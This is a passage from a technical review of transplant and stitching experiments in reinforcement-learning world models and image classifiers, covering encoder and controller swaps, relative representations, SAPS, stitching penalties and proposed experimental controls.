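A model can be useful without keeping the whole state. A value-equivalent model, for example, can discard anything that does not affect value. *DREAMSTEER* (2026) describes a system that uses a world model to choose among a robot policy's candidate actions. The system needs the model to rank the candidates consistently, but not to predict exact rewards or realistic images. *Reconstruction or Semantics?* (2026) reports that robotic world models had lower planning errors with encoders that captured the meaning of an image than with encoders suited to reproducing its pixels. This is only weak evidence against faithfulness, because a faithful model must preserve the physical state but can discard other visual detail.

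Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider require the whole state because they want a model that does not depend on the task. They contrast such a model with theories of abstraction that allow a model to lose information. Their requirement is too strong for a model that will only guide the robot to its dock, but reasonable for one meant to support any new reward.

The objection also applies mainly to state sufficiency. LRC compares predictions with the model's own encodings, so it doesn't penalize a model for discarding the lamp. The objection also can't justify the poor velocity decoding in Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider's tasks, because an agent needs to know how fast a pole is moving to predict where it will be.

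LRC can still penalise harmless errors. Suppose three plans would leave the robot 1, 2 and 3 metres short of its goal, and the model predicts 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. Every prediction is 0.5 metres too low, but the ranking is correct. Min and colleagues separated this shared error from errors in the differences between plans, for four kinds of model on four tasks. The shared error was larger in 14 of the 16 combinations. But in six of those 14, correcting the differences led to better choices than correcting the shared error, even though it left more total error. In a separate experiment with LeWM, correcting the shared error worked better on two tasks, so neither kind of error is always more harmful.

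Keeping all the relevant information does not ensure good planning either. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared four versions of LeWM on Push-T. Probes recovered the state and actions about equally well from all four, with R² differing by at most 0.03, but planning success ranged from 49.3% to 92.7%. Part of the difference lay in how well latent distance ranked random plans by their real outcomes, with a rank correlation of 0.28 for the original LeWM and 0.41 for the best planner. Ranking does not explain the whole difference, because another version reached 0.42 but succeeded in only 64.0% of episodes.

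## Swapping encoders and controllers between separately trained agents

The tests so far either kept a component with its original encoder or trained a new component to use it. A zero-shot transplant test is stricter. Its simplest version connects one agent's encoder to another agent's controller with no further training. Such a swap can fail even if both encoders do the same job.

### Two codes for one obstacle

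Suppose that two robots, A and B, have encoders that turn a camera image into two numbers.

| What the camera shows | A's code | B's code |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle on the left | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Obstacle on the right | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) |
| Charging dock straight ahead | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |

A's controller steers by the first number, turning right if it is positive, turning left if it is negative, and driving straight on if it is 0. With A's encoder, the agent avoids obstacles and reaches the dock. With B's encoder, the controller receives 0 when there is an obstacle on the left, so the agent drives straight on and hits the obstacle. When the dock is ahead, the controller receives −1, so the agent turns left, away from the dock.

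B's encoder distinguishes the three situations as well as A's does. Rotating its codes a quarter turn clockwise, so that (x, y) becomes (y, −x), makes them match A's in every row, and A's controller then works. The failed swap was therefore not evidence that either component lacked a standalone function. But if B's encoder had given both obstacles the same code, no rotation could have separated them, and the encoder would have caused the failure.

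Maiorca (2026), in *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, traces such mismatches to differences in architecture, random starting weights and the course of training. The random start alone can cause a mismatch. Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues (2024), in *R3L*, trained agents on the same version of the car-racing game with different random seeds. The intact agents averaged 829 points, but joining one agent's encoder to another's controller lowered the average to 175.

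### Describing inputs by their similarity to anchors

Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, found a way to remove many of these mismatches without a trained stitching layer. They choose a set of shared examples, called *anchors*, and describe each input by how closely its code resembles the codes of the anchors:

z = [cos(x, a₁), cos(x, a₂), …, cos(x, a_d)].

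Here x is the encoder's code for the input, and aᵢ is the same encoder's code for anchor i. The *cosine similarity*, cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖), depends only on the angle between the vectors u and v. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

Suppose the anchors are the obstacle on the left and the dock straight ahead. A new image shows some of each, and robot A encodes it as (0.6, 0.8), while robot B encodes it as (−0.8, 0.6). Comparing each robot's code for the image with its own codes for the anchors gives z = (0.6, 0.8) for both, so a controller that reads z can work with either encoder.

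Rotating or mirroring all of an encoder's codes, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves the angles unchanged, so relative representations remove these differences. They do not remove a shift. If B's encoder added (0, 1) to every code, it would lose no information, but z would change to about (0.89, 0.95). Stretching the codes along one axis also changes the angles. Moschella and colleagues note that other similarity functions could remove further differences.

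Ignoring the length of a vector can also lose information. If a robot encoded a distant obstacle as (1, 0) and a near one as (2, 0), the two would have the same relative representation, so the controller could not brake for only the near one.

### Swaps between agents trained on relative representations

A controller has to learn to use relative representations, so Ricciardi and colleagues built them into the agents' training. They trained the agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that needs no dynamics model. They defined the encoder as the network's convolutional layers and the controller as everything after them.

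The anchors have to show the same situations in every version of the game. The researchers got matching images either by recolouring the frames or by replaying the same actions on the same track in two versions.

Training an encoder also changes its codes for the anchors, so the controller has to learn from a description that keeps moving. To slow this movement, Ricciardi and colleagues replaced each anchor's code with a moving average:

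āₜ = αaₜ + (1 − α)āₜ₋₁,

where aₜ is the latest code and āₜ₋₁ is the previous average. They compared several values of α and chose 0.999. As printed, the formula would give the latest code 99.9% of the weight and hardly slow the anchors at all. Since the stated aim is to preserve part of the old codes, the two weights are probably the wrong way round.

The agents drove on green, red or blue grass, or with a more distant camera. Some agents learned a different task. The "scrambled" task reorders the commands, "no idle" removes the option of doing nothing, and "slow" penalises the agent heavily for driving above a speed limit. Before any swap, agents with relative representations scored about as well as ordinary ones, except on the slow task, where they averaged 624 and the ordinary agents averaged 996.

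Swaps between different seeds on green grass averaged 781, compared with 175 for ordinary agents. Swaps across colours did about as well. With the slow-driving controller, the averages fell to between 268 and 564, depending on the encoder. Part of this decline must come from the training method, because the agents already did the task poorly before the swap. The scores also varied widely. With the red encoder, they averaged 476 with a standard deviation of 430, so some combinations probably worked well while others failed.

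Training on several colours did not make components interchangeable between agents. Ricciardi and colleagues trained ordinary agents on grass that changed between green, red and yellow. These agents scored 839 on green and 900 on red, but swapping components between them gave average scores between −67 and 13. Agents can evidently learn to handle different colours without learning the same internal code.

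The method worked less well on three Atari games. In Pong, the intact agents won almost every point and scored 20 or 21, but swapped agents averaged between −7 and 8. In Boxing, scores fell from 88–95 to 11–66. In Breakout, the agents already scored lower than ordinary agents before the swap, and their scores usually fell further after it. Ordinary agents did even worse when swapped, losing nearly every point in Pong. Ricciardi and colleagues suggest that a small error in the code can lose a point in these games, whereas a racing agent can correct its steering a moment later.

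### Mapping one trained agent's code onto another's

Relative representations require the experimenter to train every agent in a special way. Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching*, avoid this with a method called SAPS, which works on ordinary trained agents:

1. Collect pairs of images that show the same situation in the two agents' versions of the game.
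2. Pass each image through the encoder of the agent that trained on that version, which gives pairs of codes.
3. Find a matrix R and a vector b for which Rx + b brings the first agent's codes as close as possible to the second agent's.
4. Use the first encoder and this map to supply input to the second controller.

For the two robots, R would be the quarter turn, and b would be 0. If B's encoder also added (0, 1) to every code, setting b to (−1, 0) would undo this. Relative representations cannot correct such a shift. The researchers calculate the map with a standard matrix decomposition, without using rewards or actions, so the map cannot learn to play the game, unlike an adapter trained on the task.

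The next table gives the range of average scores in the racing game. The "direct" column shows swaps between ordinary agents without conversion. The figures in that column and those for R3L repeat the earlier paper's results.

| Encoder trained with | Controller trained for | Direct | R3L | SAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green, red or blue grass | Standard driving | −4 to 175 | 776 to 810 | 786 to 859 |
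| Green, red or blue grass | Scrambled or no idle | 106 to 252 | 781 to 828 | 781 to 853 |
| Green, red or blue grass | Slow driving | 83 to 148 | 268 to 564 | 746 to 824 |
| Distant camera | Standard driving | 2 to 152 | 527 to 605 | 712 to 727 |
| Distant camera | Scrambled or no idle | 349 to 351 | 594 to 673 | 626 to 738 |
| Distant camera | Slow driving | −49 | 303 | 762 |

SAPS scored higher than R3L in 20 of the 24 combinations of encoder and controller, though often by less than the spread between runs. The largest improvement was on slow driving, where SAPS controllers worked with encoders from other agents. R3L's low scores on that task therefore do not show that a slow-driving controller depends on its own encoder.

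Ricciardi and colleagues describe the SAPS scores as comparable to those of intact agents. This is fair for the colours but generous for slow driving, where ordinary agents averaged 996 in the earlier paper, and for the distant camera, where intact agents scored 872 on the standard task and swapped agents scored at most 727.

SAPS did much worse in a version of Lunar Lander played from images. Intact agents averaged 221 on a white background and 192 on a red one. Swaps between them averaged 8 to 52 with SAPS and −444 to −390 without it. When the controller came from an agent trained in weaker gravity, SAPS averaged −242 and −204, hardly better than a direct swap. The researchers could not train R3L on this game.

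The low scores are surprising because the map had made the codes for matching images very similar. Similar codes therefore don't guarantee that a swap will work. Ricciardi and colleagues suggest that a slight mismatch can send the lander off course and make it crash. In the weaker-gravity swaps, the encoder, which learned from landings at different speeds, may also lack information that the controller needs.

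They also warn that an affine map, the matrix and shift used here, may be too simple for agents trained on very different tasks or kinds of observation. Matching images are hard to collect in games with a lot of randomness, because the same actions no longer lead to the same situations.

### What encoder and controller swaps establish

In the racing game, the swaps are good evidence that each component has a function of its own. A controller trained to drive slowly on green grass could use an encoder trained for standard driving on red grass. Co-adaptation cannot explain this, because the two had never trained together. However, the "encoder" contains only the convolutional layers, with all later processing in the "controller", so the swaps do not show that the encoder by itself works out the car's position or speed.

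The map may also contribute, since it can recombine every number in the encoder's output. Fitting the map to an untrained encoder would show how much it contributes. Tests by other research groups would also help, because Maiorca co-wrote the papers on relative representations, R3L and SAPS, which share several other authors.

### Why a dynamics model is harder to swap

None of this tests a dynamics model, because PPO agents do not have one. Moving a dynamics model to another agent requires a conversion in both directions. If T converts the new agent's latent states into the coordinates of the model's original agent, the transplanted model computes

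ẑ′ = T⁻¹(f̂(T(z), a)).

The two agents must also number their actions the same way, or the model will predict the result of "west" when the planner is evaluating "east".

Conversion errors matter more when swapping a dynamics model than when swapping an encoder. An encoder receives a new image at every step, so one bad conversion doesn't necessarily affect the next. A dynamics model works from its own earlier predictions, so a small conversion error can grow. For example, if each step enlarges the error by 20%, an error of 0.01 becomes about 0.15 after 15 steps.

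The two models may also be accurate in different situations. He et al. found that MuZero's models were most accurate for the policy from the same point in training. A transplanted model could therefore fail because the new agent behaves differently, even if the two agents' coordinates matched perfectly.

A direct test would freeze two agents, fit T from paired observations as SAPS does, and exchange only their dynamics models. Published experiments of this kind are hard to find. Most work on transferring dynamics models continues to train them after the transfer, which allows them to adapt to the new agent's other components.

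Sasso, Sabatelli and Wiering (2022), in *Multi-Source Transfer Learning for Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained one agent on four tasks at once using Dreamer, a predecessor of DreamerV3, then copied its encoder, decoder and dynamics model into an agent for a new task. They reset the weights that receive the actions, because different bodies have different actions, and then trained the whole agent. *Fractional Transfer Learning for Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) took the same approach and says it copied the dynamics model whole because the tasks share a physics engine. *Imagined Value Gradients* (2019) also transferred all three components together and then kept training them.

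The copied components helped on five of Sasso and colleagues' six tasks. On the sixth, controlling a simulated ant, the agent with copied components averaged 681, compared with 1,148 for one trained from scratch. The researchers attribute the lower score to the copied dynamics model, since the ant moves very differently from the other bodies. A second method that did not copy the dynamics model scored 1,147, which fits this explanation, but the two methods also differed in other ways.

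That second method reuses frozen components from separate agents, but those components are reward models. Sasso and colleagues gave all the agents the same frozen encoder, which reduces the coordinate problem, and fed the old reward models' predictions into a new reward model. They did not freeze the dynamics model, because that would have prevented the agent from learning the transitions of its new task.

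### Frozen dynamics models with new encoders

In *Transfer RL across Observation Feature Spaces via Model-Based Regularization*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2022) freeze an agent's dynamics model and train a new encoder to fit it when the observations change, for example from coordinates to images, but the task stays the same. The new encoder and policy learn together, with an extra loss that penalizes differences between the frozen model's prediction and the new encoder's encoding of the next observation. The researchers report faster and more stable learning across seven environments. But the new policy does not use the model to choose actions, so the experiments test the model as a training aid.

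A new encoder trained with a frozen model does not always recover the original encoding. Van Driessel and Francois-Lavet (2021), in *Component Transfer Learning for Deep RL Based on Abstract Representations*, trained two agents in a small maze, inverted the maze's colours and retrained only the encoders. With one agent's frozen components, 19 of 22 new encoders failed to recover the original encoding, compared with one of 22 with the other agent's.

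In most of the failures, the new encoder had swapped the codes for the two sides of the maze. It could still tell the sides apart, as B's encoder could in the robot example, but it gave each side the code that the frozen model had learned for the other. The training losses were small with the codes swapped, so training got stuck there. In a second set of mazes, with random layouts and rewards to collect, van Driessel and Francois-Lavet repeated the test six times with each of six agents. Some agents' frozen components worked every time and others' never did, so a bad initialization of the new encoder probably doesn't explain the failures.

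### Joining parts of two dynamics models

The closest published test to a direct swap joins halves of two different dynamics models. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) used versions of DINO-WM built on the pretrained vision encoders DINOv2, SigLIP and MAE. They connected the first three layers of one six-layer dynamics model to the last three of another, trained small adapters at the join and the output, and froze everything else. They then planned with the combined model in two simulated navigation tasks.

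| First half | Second half | Success in PointMaze | Success in Wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | DINOv2 (intact) | 100% | 90% |
| SigLIP | SigLIP (intact) | 100% | 86% |
| MAE | MAE (intact) | 88% | 56% |
| DINOv2 | SigLIP | 90% | 62% |
| SigLIP | DINOv2 | 76% | 64% |
| DINOv2 | MAE | 84% | 42% |
| SigLIP | MAE | 88% | 50% |
| MAE | DINOv2 | 74% | 2% |
| MAE | SigLIP | 72% | 0% |

In PointMaze, every combination still worked most of the time. The planner looked five steps ahead, so the combined models had to make usable predictions from their own outputs. These results suggest the halves of separately trained models can work together on an easy task, but they do not show that either whole model could replace the other. The trained adapters may also have done some of the predicting.

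Li and colleagues summarise each result by dividing its success rate by the product of the two intact models' rates. This makes weak combinations look better than they are. In Wall, DINOv2 followed by MAE scores 0.42 / (0.90 × 0.56), or 0.83, although its success rate of 0.42 is lower than that of either model alone.

The researchers attribute the near-zero scores in Wall to MAE's weaker planning there, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the intact MAE model succeeded in 56% of trials and its second half worked in up to 50% when it followed another model. The MAE model may do some work in its later layers that the other models do earlier. The adapters may also have failed to convert between the two codes. The success rates alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

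## Trained adapters and the risk that the adapter does the work

When Li, Ma and colleagues joined halves of different dynamics models, the adapters they trained may have done some of the predicting. Research on image classifiers shows how an adapter can do part of a model's task, and how an experimenter can check for this.

In *model stitching*, an experimenter takes the first i layers of one network, the donor, and everything after layer j of another, the receiver. A stitching layer T connects them, so the combined network computes

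g₍>j₎(T(f₍≤i₎(x))),

where x is the input, f₍≤i₎ is the donor's first part and g₍>j₎ is the receiver's later part. The experimenter freezes both parts and trains only T, which is usually an affine map like the one in SAPS. For images, the same map applies at every position in the picture.

*Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) distinguishes two ways to train T. *Task loss matching* adjusts T until the combined network gives as many right answers as possible. *Direct matching* ignores the answers and minimises

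average of ‖T(f₍≤i₎(x)) − g₍≤j₎(x)‖,

where g₍≤j₎(x) is the receiver's own internal vector for the same input. SAPS used direct matching.

Either method can succeed with a donor that has learned nothing. Take robot A's controller from the swapping example, which expects (1, 0) for an obstacle on the left, (−1, 0) for one on the right and (0, 1) for the dock. Suppose the donor only reports whether each half of the picture is dark, with l = 1 for a dark left half and r = 1 for a dark right half, and that only obstacles make a half dark. The affine map

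T(l, r) = (l − r, 1 − l − r)

turns these two readings into exactly the codes that the controller expects. The robot steers perfectly, but the adapter has done the encoder's job.

### Early results

Lenc and Vedaldi introduced the stitching layer in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (2014). They trained it on the task loss to test whether one image classifier could use another's internal vectors.

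Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, turned this into a general test. They measured the *stitching penalty*, which is the error of the combined network minus the error of the intact receiver. They trained pairs of networks from different random starting weights on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The networks could be stitched at any layer with a penalty of at most about three percentage points. On the larger ImageNet collection, networks that had learned their features without labels could also be stitched to a network trained with labels, and the penalty was up to about five points.

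A transplant could even improve the receiver. Bansal and colleagues replaced the lower layers of a network trained on 10,000 pictures with those of a network trained on 25,000, which reduced the receiver's error. Middle layers from a network trained on only 5,000 pictures increased it. The receiver and the type of adapter were the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the donors.

They also stitched in an untrained donor to check whether the adapter was learning the task itself. The penalty was high at later layers but low at the first few. A successful transplant of the first few layers is therefore weak evidence that those layers have learned anything.

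For two trained networks, enlarging the adapter to let it combine information from an area of up to nine by nine positions hardly changed the error, so they did not need a larger adapter. This comparison does not show what a larger adapter could do with an untrained donor.

### Stitching a late layer into an early one

Bansal and colleagues stitched only corresponding layers. In *Model Stitching* (2023), Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues tried every combination of blocks between 16 small networks, each with 10 to 18 layers and trained on CIFAR-10 to more than 90% accuracy. They expected each layer to fit only its counterpart and perhaps a few neighbours.

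A donor layer could replace almost any receiver layer whose relative position in its network was earlier than the donor's. Accuracy was close to 90% even when the two layers were far apart. Stitching an early layer in place of a much later one did not work well. Untrained networks mostly gave low accuracy, so the adapter was not simply learning to classify pictures.

Hernandez and colleagues offer two explanations. A late layer has already computed most of the answer, so the adapter may only need to pass on the class in a form that the receiver can carry through its remaining layers. Or the adapter may produce vectors that are unlike any the receiver normally gets but still happen to lead to the right class.

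Hernandez and colleagues tested the second explanation by measuring how far each adapter's output was from the receiver's own vectors. The task-trained adapters were usually further away than adapters fitted by direct matching, but not by enough to settle the question. The directly matched adapters did not reach high accuracy, even after 30 rounds of training instead of four. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that direct matching cannot separate the differences between vectors that matter for the task from those that don't.

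### Right answers from unusual vectors

Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, found stronger evidence for the second explanation. They used CIFAR-10 to train ten convolutional networks (ResNet-18) and ten vision transformers (ViT-Ti), which process a picture as a sequence of patches. They then applied two sanity checks to several similarity measures. Within one network, each layer should be most similar to itself, and between two networks of the same design, to its counterpart.

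The table shows how often each measure picked the right layer. The last row gives the rate for random guessing among the eight ResNet blocks or the 12 transformer blocks. *Centred kernel alignment* compares which pictures two layers treat as similar, without stitching the layers together.

| Measure | Itself, ResNet | Itself, transformer | Counterpart, ResNet | Counterpart, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
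| Task loss matching | 63.75% | 24.17% | 35.28% | 10.00% |
| Direct matching, scored by accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66.39% | 11.85% |
| Direct matching, scored by distance | 100% | 100% | 92.50% | 25.19% |
| Centred kernel alignment | 100% | 100% | 96.11% | 34.81% |
| Random guess | 12.5% | 8.3% | 12.5% | 8.3% |

Every adapter started from the direct-matching solution, which passes the first check perfectly, so the later training on the task caused the failures. The check is strict, however, because if several layers all give nearly full accuracy, a tiny difference decides which one counts as most similar. A transplant test only measures whether a component works in its new place, so these failures matter less for that test than what the adapters passed to the receiver.

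Balogh and Jelasity trained a separate detector for each layer to recognise vectors that the receiver would not normally produce there. In most cases with task loss matching, the detector separated the adapter's vectors from the receiver's own almost perfectly, even though the combined network classified pictures well. Some adapters that connected a layer to itself also produced abnormal vectors, although they could have left the layer's output unchanged.

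Robot A's controller shows why this is possible. It turns right whenever the first number is positive, so an adapter that outputs (100, 0) for an obstacle on the left causes the same turn as one that outputs (1, 0). Both have the same task loss, but direct matching would give the first an error of 99. A network with more layers allows many more ways to get the same task loss from different adapter outputs.

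With direct matching, accuracy was high only when the adapter's vectors looked normal to the detector. But direct matching can reject a usable component, because it penalises every difference from the receiver's vectors, including differences that the later layers ignore. Balogh and Jelasity still consider task loss matching suitable for showing that two parts are not compatible. If an adapter fails even when training lets it produce any vector that helps, an unusual choice of coordinates is unlikely to explain the failure.

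### Networks that rely on different cues

Normal-looking vectors do not guarantee that two networks do the same job. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) showed that networks relying on different cues, such as colour, can be stitched together successfully. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, found that direct matching also has this problem.

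One of their donors learned from CIFAR-10 pictures with added pixels whose colour revealed the class. On ordinary pictures it did only slightly better than chance. They stitched it into an ordinary network, the receiver, and tested the combined network on pictures with the added pixels. When the stitch was at one of the deeper layers, the combined network's output agreed closely with the receiver's, whichever way they trained the adapter.

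Their remedy, *invariance-aware stitching*, also examines what the donor ignores:

1. For each training picture, start with random noise and adjust it until the donor gives it almost the same internal vector as the picture.
2. Train the adapter on the adjusted noise, using the receiver's own response to the noise as the target.
3. Test the combined network on ordinary pictures.

Suppose a donor recognises the charging dock by a green sticker, while the receiver recognises it by its shape. The sticker and the shape always appear together in ordinary pictures, so an adapter can translate "sticker" into "dock". But the noise that matches a picture of the dock may contain only a green patch. The receiver does not detect a dock in it, so the adapter learns a different translation, and the combined network then fails on the real dock. Using correct labels as the target would defeat the purpose,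 because the noise would keep the label "dock".

With this method, agreement for the donor trained on coloured pixels quickly fell to chance. Athanasiadis and colleagues also tested whether an adapter could use a cue that neither network had learned. They stitched a donor trained on ten ImageNet classes into a CIFAR-10 network and added the coloured pixels only to the pictures used for stitching. Ordinary adapters used the pixels under every training objective, including direct matching. Invariance-aware stitching greatly reduced their reliance on the pixels, often to almost nothing.

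The repair can make transplant tests too strict. Two encoders may ignore different details that never matter in the agent's environment, so a donor could fail on artificial noise and still work well in the receiver. Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that there is no independent standard for judging which measure of similarity is right, and their experiments cover only image classifiers.

### Stitching in both directions

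Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, start from a different weakness, which is that most stitching experiments run in one direction. They define *usable information* as the information that a limited set of predictors can extract from a vector. For a fixed receiver and a chosen type of adapter, the usable information that the donor lacks is

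max(0, lowest loss of the combined network − loss of the intact receiver).

This is essentially Bansal and colleagues' stitching penalty, measured with the training loss and with negative values set to zero. Almudévar and Ortega show that two layers are equivalent for a task only if this penalty is zero in both directions. In practice, they divide the combined network's accuracy by the intact receiver's accuracy, do the same in the other direction, and keep the lower ratio.

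For example, one encoder may record only which side an obstacle is on, while another also records its distance. An adapter can convert the second code into the first, but no adapter can restore the distance that the first encoder left out. With an adapter, either encoder can replace the other if the robot only has to steer, but the first can't replace the second if the robot must also brake for near obstacles. The result of the transplant therefore depends on the task as well as on the networks.

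Almudévar and Ortega compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 trained image classifiers and found that stitching often worked much better in one direction than in the other. They also used CIFAR-100, which sorts pictures into 100 narrow classes and 20 broad ones, and found that with the same networks, layers were almost always at least as similar on the broad classes as on the narrow ones.

Requiring stitching to work in both directions would rule out the distant layers that Hernandez and colleagues stitched, since only the late-to-early stitches worked. A late layer's output still contains the class, which is all the task needs. A small adapter from an early layer to a late one would have to perform the computation of all the layers in between.

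But the requirement does not rule out unusual vectors, because an adapter trained on the task loss could produce them in both directions and still get a perfect score. Networks that rely on different cues could also pass if both cues are present in the test pictures. And a transplant may need only one direction, since an encoder that records more than the controller's old encoder can still be a good replacement for it.

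### Cutting one network and retraining half of it

A failed transplant doesn't show that the component is useless, because the network that receives it may not have learned to use it. *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2014) includes a control, with no adapter and no second task, that helps to tell a useless component from a network that hasn't learned to use it.

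They divided ImageNet's 1,000 classes at random into two sets of 500, with about 645,000 pictures each, and trained an eight-layer network on each set. They then cut the networks after layer n, for every n from 1 to 7, and built two kinds of new network:

- **Same-task network:** the first n layers come from a network trained on the same classes and stay frozen. The remaining layers start from random weights and learn those classes again.
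- **Transfer network:** the same procedure, but the frozen layers come from the network trained on the other 500 classes.

The original networks classified 62.5% of test pictures correctly. The same-task networks matched this when the cut came after layer 1 or 2. They did worse when it came after layers 3 to 6, especially 4 and 5, but the loss was small by layer 6 and negligible after layer 7.

The task and the pictures had not changed, so the frozen layers cannot have been specialised for something else. They must also have contained the necessary information, because the original upper layers had used them successfully. Yosinski and colleagues conclude that neighbouring layers had co-adapted, and that training the upper layers alone could not find the same solution again. When they trained the copied layers too, accuracy returned to normal. Accuracy also recovered when the frozen layers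 extended nearly to the output, but this is weaker evidence of independence because only one or two layers had to be relearned.

The control also changes how to read the transfer results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the original network scores 62%, the same-task network 58% and the transfer network 56%. If you compared only the original and transfer networks, you might attribute the whole six-point loss to the new classes, but four of those points come from cutting the network. In the actual experiment, Yosinski and colleagues found that lost co-adaptation explained most of the drop at layers 3 to 5, and specialisation for the old classes explained most of it at layers 6 and 7.

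The drop in accuracy also depends on how different the tasks are. With the cut after layer 7, accuracy fell by about eight percentage points between the random halves, and by about 25 when one network had learned man-made objects and the other natural ones.

For a world model, the corresponding control is to freeze the model and train a new policy on the old reward before trying a new reward. Lu and colleagues did something close to this when they trained new policies for the original Atari games. But their policies learned only from simulated experience, so the lower scores could have been caused by model errors, co-adaptation, or both.

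### Controls for a transplant

These experiments suggest four controls for a transplant that uses a trained adapter.

| Control | Procedure | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Random donor | Repeat the transplant with an untrained component of the same design | An adapter, or a network structure, that produces the result without a trained component |
| Limited adapter | Start with the simplest adapter and enlarge it in steps | An adapter that has learned part of the component's function |
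| Same-network cut | Rejoin the two halves of one network with a new adapter; separately, freeze one half and retrain the other | Faults in the adapter's training, and co-adaptation |
| New inputs | Test the combined network on inputs unlike those used to fit the adapter | An adapter that relies on accidental patterns in its training data |

The random donor gives a baseline that the trained donor has to beat. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) proposes stitching from a random network to measure unwanted learning. The baseline has to come from the same task, network and cut. Bansal and colleagues found that retraining all the receiver's layers could hide the difference between a trained and an untrained donor. In Yosinski and colleagues' networks, by contrast, accuracy fell almost to chance once the first three layers were random, even though the upper layers had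 been trained to use them.

The joined dynamics models need the same baseline. If an untrained first half did nearly as well with the same kind of adapters, the joined models' success would reveal little about the trained first halves.

No single limit on the adapter is right for every test. Almudévar and Ortega prove that allowing more kinds of map can raise the measured similarity of two sets of vectors but never lower it. Passing when only rotations are allowed is therefore stronger evidence than passing when any affine map is allowed, and both are stronger than passing with a multilayer network. Reporting the simplest adapter that works makes results easier to compare. A random donor is still needed even with a small adapter, because the two light readings in the robot example needed only an affine map.

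Testing should start with cutting a single network and rejoining its own halves, before any halves are exchanged between networks. Rejoining the halves of the DINOv2 dynamics model with new adapters should restore the intact model's success rates. If it doesn't, a failure with halves of different models could be due to how the adapters were trained.

New inputs have to be ones where a shortcut learned by the adapter would fail. Athanasiadis and colleagues showed that their adapter relied on telltale pixels by moving the pixel patterns to the wrong classes. Fresh pictures with the patterns still in the right classes would have made the adapter look good. For an agent, the equivalent would be a new maze layout, or an obstacle in a colour that used to mark the dock.

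For a dynamics model, the experimenter should also measure the combined model's errors over a whole plan. An adapter fitted only to encoded images may fail on later simulated steps, when the latent states it receives no longer resemble those encoded images.
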